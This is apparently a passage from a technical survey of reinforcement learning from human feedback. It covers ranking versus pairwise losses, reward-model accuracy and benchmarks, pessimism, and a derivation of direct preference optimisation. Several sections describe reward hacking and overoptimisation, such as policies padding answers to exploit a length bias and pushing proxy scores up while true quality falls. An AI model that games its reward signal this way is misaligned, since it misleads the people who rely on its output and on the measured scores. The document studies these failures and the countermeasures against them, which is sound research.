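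The whole-ranking loss gives longer rankings more weight, roughly in proportion to the information they contain, unlike InstructGPT's averaged loss. When all responses have equal scores, the loss is $\log 9! = 12.8$ for a ranking of nine responses and $\log 4! = 3.2$ for a ranking of four.

### What splitting costs when the model is right

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two losses mathematically in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. Fixing the features is like training only the final layer of a language model. InstructGPT's training adjusted the features too, as they acknowledge.

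Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true weights as the number of rankings grows. Splitting rankings into pairs works because the Plackett-Luce model gives each pair the same probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model, whatever other responses are in the ranking. The loss for each pair is therefore correct on its own, even though the product of the pair probabilities isn't the probability of the ranking.

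This holds only if the developer keeps all the pairs. Neighbouring pairs determine the rest, but training on them alone can distort the estimated strengths. Suppose A has strength 3 and B and C each have strength 1. A should beat B 75% of the time, but among rankings where A and B are neighbours, A ranks above B only 69% of the time. The reward model would therefore underestimate A's lead.

The whole-ranking method has a smaller asymptotic variance than the pair loss, so with many rankings its estimates vary less from one dataset to another. This follows from the general result that maximising the probability of the data makes the best use of a large sample when the model is right. The pair loss treats the pairs from one ranking as separate judgements even though their evidence overlaps, so it gives some evidence too much weight.

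If all responses are equally good, a whole ranking of $K$ responses gives as much precision as $2(K - H_K)$ independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K}$. If the ranking is split into its pairs, the equivalent number of independent comparisons is $3K(K-1)/(2(K+1))$.

| Responses | Pairs | Worth as a whole ranking | Worth after splitting | Extra rankings needed after splitting |
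|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 comparisons | 2.3 comparisons | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 9% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 14% |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but it gives about as much information as 12 independent comparisons when used whole and 11 when split into pairs. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the ranking itself, and splitting adds a little more. These figures would change if the responses differed in quality.

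Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with rankings of four and nine responses. They drew three features per response and the true weights from a normal distribution, then fitted both methods to between 10 and 500 rankings. Both methods converged, but the whole-ranking method had the smaller error, by a wider margin for nine responses than for four.

Their error bounds for finite datasets favor splitting instead, because the bound for the whole-ranking method contains a factor that grows with $K$ and the bound for splitting does not. They attribute this to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier guarantees of this kind fail to improve, and can get worse, as rankings get longer. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), Lee, Yi and Oh prove that longer rankings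 do help if the learner chooses informative items to rank.

Better estimates of the weights don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show that always choosing the highest-scoring response can fail whether the weights are fitted to whole rankings or to pairs.

### Why developers still split rankings

Lambert notes that the Starling models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, used a whole-ranking loss, but that most preference tuning still uses the Bradley-Terry model. Many datasets contain only two responses per prompt, which makes the two losses identical. For longer rankings, there are several possible reasons to prefer pairs, of varying strength.

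Incomplete rankings are a weak reason to train on pairs, because the Plackett-Luce model handles a top choice or a top three directly. The model is harder to use when the labels leave other gaps. If a labeller says only that A beats C and B beats D, the program has to add up the probabilities of all six orders consistent with both comparisons. With pairs, it adds two terms to the loss, one for each comparison.

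Ties cause a similar problem, because the basic Plackett-Luce model assigns probabilities only to rankings without ties. One solution is to treat a tie as an unknown order. If B and C tie in the example, the program adds the probability of A, B, C, D (0.10) to that of A, C, B, D (0.12) and uses the total, 0.22. This is easy for small groups, but it treats a judgement that two responses are equally good as missing information about which is better.

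Splitting a ranking into pairs makes it easy to drop ties, but whether this is harmless depends on how ties arise. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) explains that Davidson's model makes the probability of a tie proportional to a geometric mean, here of the two responses' strengths. The untied comparisons then still follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under the Rao-Kupper model, they don't. With strengths of 3 and 1 and $\kappa = 2$, the better response wins 81% of the untied comparisons instead of 75%, so dropping ties exaggerates its lead.

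When several judges each compare different pairs, there is good reason to train on pairs. The judges produce no single ranking, and their labels may form a cycle. The comparisons are also closer to independent, so the pair loss is a suitable likelihood and Plackett-Luce offers no advantage. But if every judge ranks the full set, each ranking can contribute its own term to the loss.

It is harder to say which method is more robust when the ranking model is wrong. Splitting is slightly more robust if labellers work from the bottom up, repeatedly removing the response they judge worst, with a chance of removal proportional to $e^{-r}$. Every pair still follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, so splitting remains accurate. The Plackett-Luce loss is derived for picks from the top, so it gets the scores slightly wrong. For two responses of strength 3 and one of strength 1, the fitted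 scores imply that each stronger response beats the weak one 73% of the time, when the true figure is 75%.

Splitting doesn't help when people want different things. In the earlier example of five people ranking colours, two chose the order red, green, blue and three chose blue, red, green. Fitting each loss to these five rankings gives the following results:

| Loss | Highest-scoring colour | Predicted share choosing red over blue |
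|---|---|---|
| Best choice only | Blue | 40% |
| Whole ranking | Red | 62% |
| Split pairs | Red | 58% |

The true share is 40%, and using the whole ranking puts the prediction further from it than splitting the ranking into pairs does. The best-choice loss gets this pair right but pushes green's score down without limit, because nobody ranked green first. All three losses would lead to the same scores if the Plackett-Luce model were true, so the choice between them matters more when the model is false.

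*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies a different kind of robustness, which is how much one predicted preference changes when others change slightly. Suppose C beats B 2% of the time. If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats B in about half of comparisons. If A beats C 99.99% of the time, the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 96%, which doesn't match its formula).

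They find that Plackett-Luce probabilities for three or more responses are less sensitive in this sense, but this result concerns the probabilities of whole rankings. The same reward scores imply the same pair probabilities whichever loss was used to train the model, so its predictions for pairs remain just as sensitive.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) questions the value of long rankings under either loss. In the Plackett-Luce model, pairs that share no response are independent. A researcher could therefore put several copies of A and B in one ranking and get several independent comparisons of A with B. A person who misjudged A once would probably misjudge every copy, so some of the theoretical benefit may be an artefact of the model.

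### Head-to-head comparisons

In the clearest recent comparison, Katkuri and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five pictures of the scene at a time by how close the task was to completion. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings with either the Plackett-Luce loss or the split-pair loss, and used its scores to train the arm by reinforcement learning. Each training run collected its own pictures, so the rankings were made in the same way for both losses but were not identical.

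The table shows how often the trained arm succeeded, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Pictures per ranking | Plackett-Luce | Split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
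| Press button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Split pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54% overall, compared with 52% for Plackett-Luce. Only the last row had a p-value below 0.05, and that p-value rose from 0.045 to 0.405 after correcting for the nine comparisons. The paper still presents this row as evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

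The experiment could not have detected a small advantage, because success rates varied so much between runs, from 0% to 100% in one of the door-closing conditions. The calculation above suggests that splitting rankings of three to five items into pairs wastes only 4–9% of the data, and a loss that small would not have shown up.

Longer rankings did not clearly help either. When the image model compared only two pictures at a time, with the same number of requests, the success rates on the three tasks were 89%, 39% and 38%. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee and colleagues also found that splitting rankings into pairs worked better in practice than using the Plackett-Luce loss on the same feedback, even though their theory favoured rankings.

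Collecting longer lists may help even with a pairwise loss. *Listwise Reward Estimation* uses binary search to insert each new example into a growing ranked list, then trains on pairs from that list. It reports better reward estimates than those from independent pairs, a benefit that comes from how the comparisons are collected.

*ResponseRank* uses the Plackett-Luce loss to rank the comparisons themselves by strength of preference, which pairs of responses can't express. For instance, it can treat a faster decision as a sign of a stronger preference. It also adds an item with a fixed strength of zero at the bottom of each list, so the network also learns which response won each comparison.

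Some methods apply ranking losses directly to a language model, without a reward model. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes two. LiPO weights each pair by how much it affects a measure of ranking quality, and PRO contrasts the best remaining response with the others at each step. These methods can do well for reasons unrelated to reward-model accuracy, so their results don't show which loss is better for reward modelling.

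The robot results only partly apply to text. The statistical argument is the same, so a large gain from changing the loss alone would be surprising for short rankings of responses too. But the robot's reward model was a small image network, and its pictures had a fairly clear order, such as how far the drawer was open. A text reward model starts from a pretrained language model and has to judge qualities that people disagree about. The prompt also required the image model to rank every picture even if the differences were subtle, whereas InstructGPT's labellers could declare ties.

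A researcher could test this directly on text by fitting both losses to the same human rankings, with the same starting model and separately tuned learning rates, and comparing their predictions on new prompts. Rankings of nine responses would be the most informative, because the expected advantage is larger for them and labellers are more likely to depart from the statistical model.

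## How well the learned score predicts preferences, and what happens when it is optimised

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of new comparisons in which it scores the labeller's chosen response higher. Random scores would give 50%. Even a perfect reward model would fall well short of 100%, because labellers disagree.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

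If 80% of labellers would choose response A over response B, a reward model can match a randomly chosen labeller at most 80% of the time on this pair. Two randomly chosen labellers would agree only 68% of the time, so a good reward model can predict a person's choice more accurately than another person's choice does.

Let $q$ be the share of labellers who choose the more popular response in a pair. The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy in predicting a single labeller's choice is the average of $q$ over the dataset, while the rate at which two labellers agree is the average of $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 73%, if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, to 84%, if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

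The ceiling also depends on what people are judging. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed repeated judgements in the MultiPref dataset. Annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs when judging overall quality, but their judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent for 87% of pairs.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new labellers almost as well as those of the labellers they were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the held-out labellers. The models had mostly learned tastes that the labellers shared, although all the labellers worked for one project under the same instructions.

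To measure how accuracy grows with scale, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 percentage points to accuracy, and doubling the data added about 1.1. At that rate, gaining five points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single person. Even on summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on, it matched labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers matched each other 66.9%.

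### RewardBench 2 and current scores

Human choices are a noisy standard, so some benchmarks use responses that researchers can mark as right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, a reward model scores four responses to each prompt and gets credit only if it scores the one right response highest, so random guessing averages 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones.

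The table below compares two kinds of judge. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average in the 2025 paper, 84.1 with Ties included. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that writes out its judgement, in *Beyond Rubrics*, first with a plain prompt and then with a written evaluation guide for each domain. They left out Ties.

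| Domain | What the right response does | Skywork-Reward-V2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 69.1 | 84.4 |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 45.0 | 76.1 |
| Mathematics | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 | 70.7 | 84.7 |
| Safety | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
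| Focus | Stays on topic | 98.4 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Average of these five | | 84.7 | 68.3 | 86.8 |

The guide raised the judge's average by 18.5 points without changing the judge's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the guides itself, using 100 cases per domain with known answers, then kept the versions that worked best on those cases. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning this benchmark's conventions, such as when a refusal counts as correct.

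The two-point lead over Skywork-Reward-V2 is also uncertain. Removing the 100 cases used for the guide left only 60 for precise instructions, so the 76.1% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Written criteria can make a judge worse. When Qwen3-8B, a smaller language model, wrote new criteria for every prompt before judging, its average fell from 57.0 to 50.6.

Scores are lower when the test is agreement with human choices. PPE, another benchmark, has one part that tests agreement with human preferences and another that tests correctness. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on preferences and 75.1% on correctness. GPT-4o, an older judge, scored about 67% on each. Disagreement among labellers probably explains some of the shortfall on preferences, but benchmark scores alone cannot show how much.

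### Personal preferences and social bias

A reward model with high average accuracy can still misjudge what a particular user wants. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses to each task in different styles, then wrote prompts that each called for one of them. For example, one prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked the fitting response higher in 69.97% of pairs, and first among all four only 49.27% of the time. Since the prompt described what the user wanted, disagreement between users can't explain these errors.

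Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested models on preferences that the prompt did not state. They generated 2,830 pairs of responses in which one met a user's personal criteria and the other avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any domain, 75.94%, and the best scalar model reached 74.95%.

The main test withheld the user's history, so a reward model could not infer an unusual preference. The model's accuracy was above chance partly because personal criteria overlap with general quality. Human raters also gave the rejected responses lower marks for helpfulness (4.30 to 4.55 out of 5) than the chosen ones (4.89 to 4.97). Adding the raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered when another model first turned the history into a list of criteria.

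In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models for social bias using pairs of sentences that continued the same text, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. Leading models tended to score the sentence that contradicted the stereotype higher for race and religion, but lower for gender and profession. These opposite biases could cancel out in an average over all four categories, making a model look neutral.

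Across 24 models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance with so few models, so a developer who cares about gender bias would have to test for it directly.

### Does a better benchmark score give a better policy?

How well a reward model works depends on how the developer uses its score. The simplest use is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models this way, with each picking from 16 responses to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models' average scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

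The link was much weaker for policy training. The researchers used PPO to train the same starting model under 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar task averages, around 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when used for training. These reward models had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Developers may therefore do better to train their own reward model with a leading model's method, using the policy's starting model and prompts, than to download the leading model.

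Best-of-$N$ sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model keeps scoring the kind of response it was tested on. Policy training changes the responses, so scoring errors that were rare at the start can become common. *RewardBench 2* cites work by Razin and others showing that training is also affected by how widely the scores of a policy's responses vary. If a reward model orders the responses correctly but scores them almost equally, PPO has little signal to train on.

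*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out judgements, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and when each was used to train a copy of the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving in independent tests. The other policy's average score across general tasks, science, programming and instruction following collapsed.

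Better benchmarks might predict such failures, but there is little evidence for this so far. Ma and colleagues present their personal benchmark as a faithful guide to policy quality, but across six reward models its rank correlation with policy quality was only 0.26 for best-of-$N$ and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, even though each model's accuracy was measured on many pairs.

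### Length and other shortcuts

A reward model learns any feature that helps it predict choices, including features that merely accompany quality. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the training comparisons because it usually contains more information. A network that only gave the longer response a bonus of 0.41 points would predict this share exactly and reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.673. Further training should make the score depend on the information itself, but some of the length bonus may remain. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

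Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model by asking labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

Because people judged the same kind of edit, this comparison separates the reward model's bias towards length, which its overall accuracy did not show, from any preference people have for longer summaries. The reward model's overall accuracy was so close to people's that it must have done better than they did on the other edits, unless fewer than about a tenth of all edits shortened the summary.

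However, when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it described the wrong person doing something, the same reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

The policies learned to write longer summaries, even though the team had chosen training posts whose human-written summaries were all between 24 and 48 tokens. Controlling for length lowered the share of comparisons the policies won against the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. The largest policy still won about 65%, so length explained some but not most of the improvement.

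Larger reward models may rely less on response length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained policies with reward models of different sizes. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses. It also did about 3% better on a mathematics test than the policy trained with the smallest, but the choice of reward model changed programming results by less than 1%.

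### When optimisation makes responses worse

Overoptimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated the effect of optimising a learned score with an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL penalty to train a range of policies with PPO, from lightly to heavily optimised. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

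Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the score became anti-correlated with human preference.

One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Its summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so each token contributed more than 5 on average. The tokens it wrote were typically more than 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. Few of the reward model's training examples can have resembled these summaries.

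Random error alone would not cause this decline. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the score by about 2.5 on average. Half of that increase is error, but true quality still rises by about 1.25, and it would rise further with more responses. Quality falls only if the errors grow faster than the real improvement as the policy moves into unfamiliar text, or if harmful features raise the score.

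The reward model was also less accurate on the text that policy training produced. When both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, the final reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. They still did better than ROUGE, whose agreement with labellers fell from about 57% on summaries from supervised models to about 50% on these. In best-of-$N$ tests, choosing summaries by ROUGE score also stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than choosing them with a reward model.

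Later studies looked for regular patterns in the decline. Asking people about every policy would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the finding that the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then levels off or falls.

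The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods which train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise, sometimes before the end of one pass through the data.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. They imagine a large collection of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them suitable. If the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$, its average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

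$$\Delta \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ limits the gain because an inequality about probability distributions implies that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The number of comparisons limits how much the policy can improve. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt, and the labels contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. On average, the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean.

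Allowing a divergence much larger than $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further benefit. In this model, it also does no harm if the score is the expected true reward given the labels. A trained network's score only approximates that expectation, and its errors can make the true reward decline instead of levelling off.

For their experiments, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The usual estimate of the KL divergence from picking the best of $N$ responses is

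$$K_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.0 for 8,192. For each proxy, the team recorded the highest true reward at any value of $N$.

This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The first two formulas therefore fit almost equally well, though for the larger proxies the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was statistically significant. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%.

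The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the simulated labels. But the team found each peak by looking at the true reward, which a developer does not have. They also simulated optimisation by selecting or reweighting the starting model's responses, whereas PPO can push a policy towards text that the starting model would almost never write. They left policy training and human preferences for future work.

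### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that more comparisons may not help if they cover the wrong responses. A greedy policy always picks the response with the highest fitted score. For any number of comparisons greater than one, the paper constructs a problem with four possible responses in which this policy's expected true reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the failure doesn't come from using too small a network.

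This is consistent with their proof that the fitted weights approach the true ones, because the proof measures error only in the directions that the comparisons cover. A response that appears in almost no comparisons can have a badly wrong score while barely increasing the measured error, as in the earlier three-option example of overfitting.

Their solution is pessimism, which means lowering each score according to its uncertainty. Suppose response A has a fitted score of 1.0, known to within 0.1, and response B has a score of 3.0, known only to within 4.0. The greedy policy picks B. A pessimistic policy picks A, because the lowest plausible scores are 0.9 for A and −1.0 for B.

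The full method considers every set of weights compatible with the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = (\bar{\phi}_\pi - v)^{\top} \hat{\theta} \;-\; c\, \big\lVert (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2} (\bar{\phi}_\pi - v) \big\rVert$$

Here $\bar{\phi}_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and $\hat{\theta}$ contains the fitted weights. The first term is therefore the policy's average score relative to a reference point $v$. The second term is the penalty for uncertainty, which is large when a policy relies on features that rarely differed between the compared responses. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much those responses differed in each feature, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The factor $c$ shrinks as the amount of data grows.

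The reference point matters because comparisons only measure differences in score. Suppose one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second feature but not the first, so the first response's absolute score is completely uncertain. Setting the reference $v$ to the other response's features removes the shared first feature and leaves finite uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

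In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. More generally, the bound on its shortfall depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses. The data need not cover every bad response, because the penalty makes the policy less likely to choose responses whose scores are uncertain. A greedy policy needs much wider coverage, since an error in any response's score can lead it to choose the wrong response.

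Zhu and colleagues note that this method may not be directly usable with a neural network, and they use their analysis to justify the KL penalty. For InstructGPT, the penalty kept the policy near the kind of text that most of the comparisons covered.

But the KL penalty is only a crude form of pessimism. It is the same whether the policy moves towards a kind of response that labellers have compared thousands of times or equally far towards one they have never seen. It also provides no protection if the reference policy often writes responses that the comparisons don't cover.

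### Countermeasures since 2025

Methods that measure uncertainty more directly have so far brought modest gains. Wang and colleagues' reward model generates 32 possible scores for each response instead of one. Ranking responses by their average score minus 0.4 standard deviations improved accuracy at picking the best response in every test, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 points.

This was a mild test, with at most 32 responses to choose from. The theory calls for a penalty on missing data, but the spread of scores also reflects disagreement between people, which can be large even for a familiar kind of response. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model at all. On RMB, another benchmark, setting aside the 30% most uncertain decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

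Another approach is to extend the training data's coverage by collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses and retraining the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that Wolf and others found this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The new labels correct errors that the policy has already exploited, and the next round of training can lead it to exploit others.

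*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists two further approaches. WARM merges several reward models into one, which should cancel some of the errors they don't share but cannot remove a bias they all learned from the same labels. ODIN splits the reward into parts so that a developer can separate a feature the policy might exploit from the rest of the score, but the developer has to know which feature to look for.

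## Treating a whole response as one action

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in a bandit environment, where each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. The response does not affect the next prompt, and the user never replies. This simplification was reasonable because labellers classified 45.6% of the prompts as text generation and only 8.4% as chat. Someone who asks for a product description can usually judge it without a further exchange.

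### One name for two simplifications

The word "bandit" covers two choices that developers can make separately. The first is to learn the reward from labellers' judgements of complete responses, using a reward model that gives each response a single score. The second is to train the policy with an algorithm that treats the response as one choice and gives every token in it the same credit or blame.

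InstructGPT's reward model scored whole responses, but PPO calculated a separate training signal for each token. Scoring whole responses and training the policy on one signal per response are separate choices, so evidence that a policy can learn well from one signal per response doesn't show that one judgement per response captures everything people care about.

### The assumptions and their benefits

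The full bandit view makes three assumptions, and each simplifies the work.

| Assumption | Labelling | Theory | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts do not depend on earlier responses | Labellers can judge comparisons in any order | Each prompt is a separate problem | Developers can collect prompts once and process them in parallel |
| The reward depends only on the prompt and the finished text | One judgement covers the whole response | One number replaces a reward for every token | The reward model scores each response once |
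| Nothing follows the response | Labellers need not guess what the user will do next | There are no future rewards to predict | Training needs no real or simulated user |

When a prompt contains an earlier conversation, the bandit view treats that conversation as fixed, even if the policy being trained would have written its earlier turns differently.

The second assumption can fail when a response acts on the world. The same command to delete a folder may be harmless on one computer and disastrous on another.

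### The best policy under the KL penalty

Treating a response as one action makes it possible to write down the best policy exactly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation, which builds on earlier work. For a single prompt, the training objective is

$$J_x(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[ r(x, y) - \beta\, \ell_y \right], \qquad \ell_y = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

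Now define a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \Big( \log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big)$$

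Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the egg question has only three possible responses:

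| Response | Reference probability | Score | Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 0.30 | 1 | 2.217 | 78.3% |
| Twelve minutes | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 21.2% |
| A refusal | 0.10 | −1 | 0.014 | 0.5% |

The third column of numbers adds up to $Z(x) = 2.83$. The best policy still gives the wrong cooking time in 21% of its responses because the reference policy gave that answer a high probability. A response with a reference probability of zero would still have a probability of zero under the best policy, however high its score.

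For real text, $Z(x)$ can't be computed because it is a sum over every response the model could write. PPO therefore approaches the best policy by sampling responses from the model and adjusting their probabilities.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids computing $Z(x)$ by using the formula in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues start with a policy, rather than a reward, and rearrange the formula to find the reward for which that policy is best. This determines the reward except for the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$.

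The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels, like any other offset $f(x)$. In the egg example, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.48 for six minutes and −0.52 for twelve. Both are below the true scores by $\beta \log Z(x) = 0.52$, but the difference between them is still exactly 1.

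Putting the policy's implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one preference tuple:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the log-ratio for the chosen response, its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy, and $\ell_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. Training requires only the probabilities that these two policies assign to the two recorded responses, so there is no need to train a separate reward model or generate text. The normalising term also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, so the method works with full rankings.

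Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the implied rewards rank in the wrong order get the most weight, as in reward-model training. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

Rafailov et al. (2023) tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models with up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. They also proved that DPO's implied reward can represent any reward function up to an offset that depends only on the prompt, so expressing the reward in terms of the policy doesn't restrict which preferences the model can fit.

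But DPO learns only from recorded responses, whereas a separate reward model can score millions of new ones, including responses with mistakes that appear only after training has begun. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

### A bandit reward in a token-level algorithm

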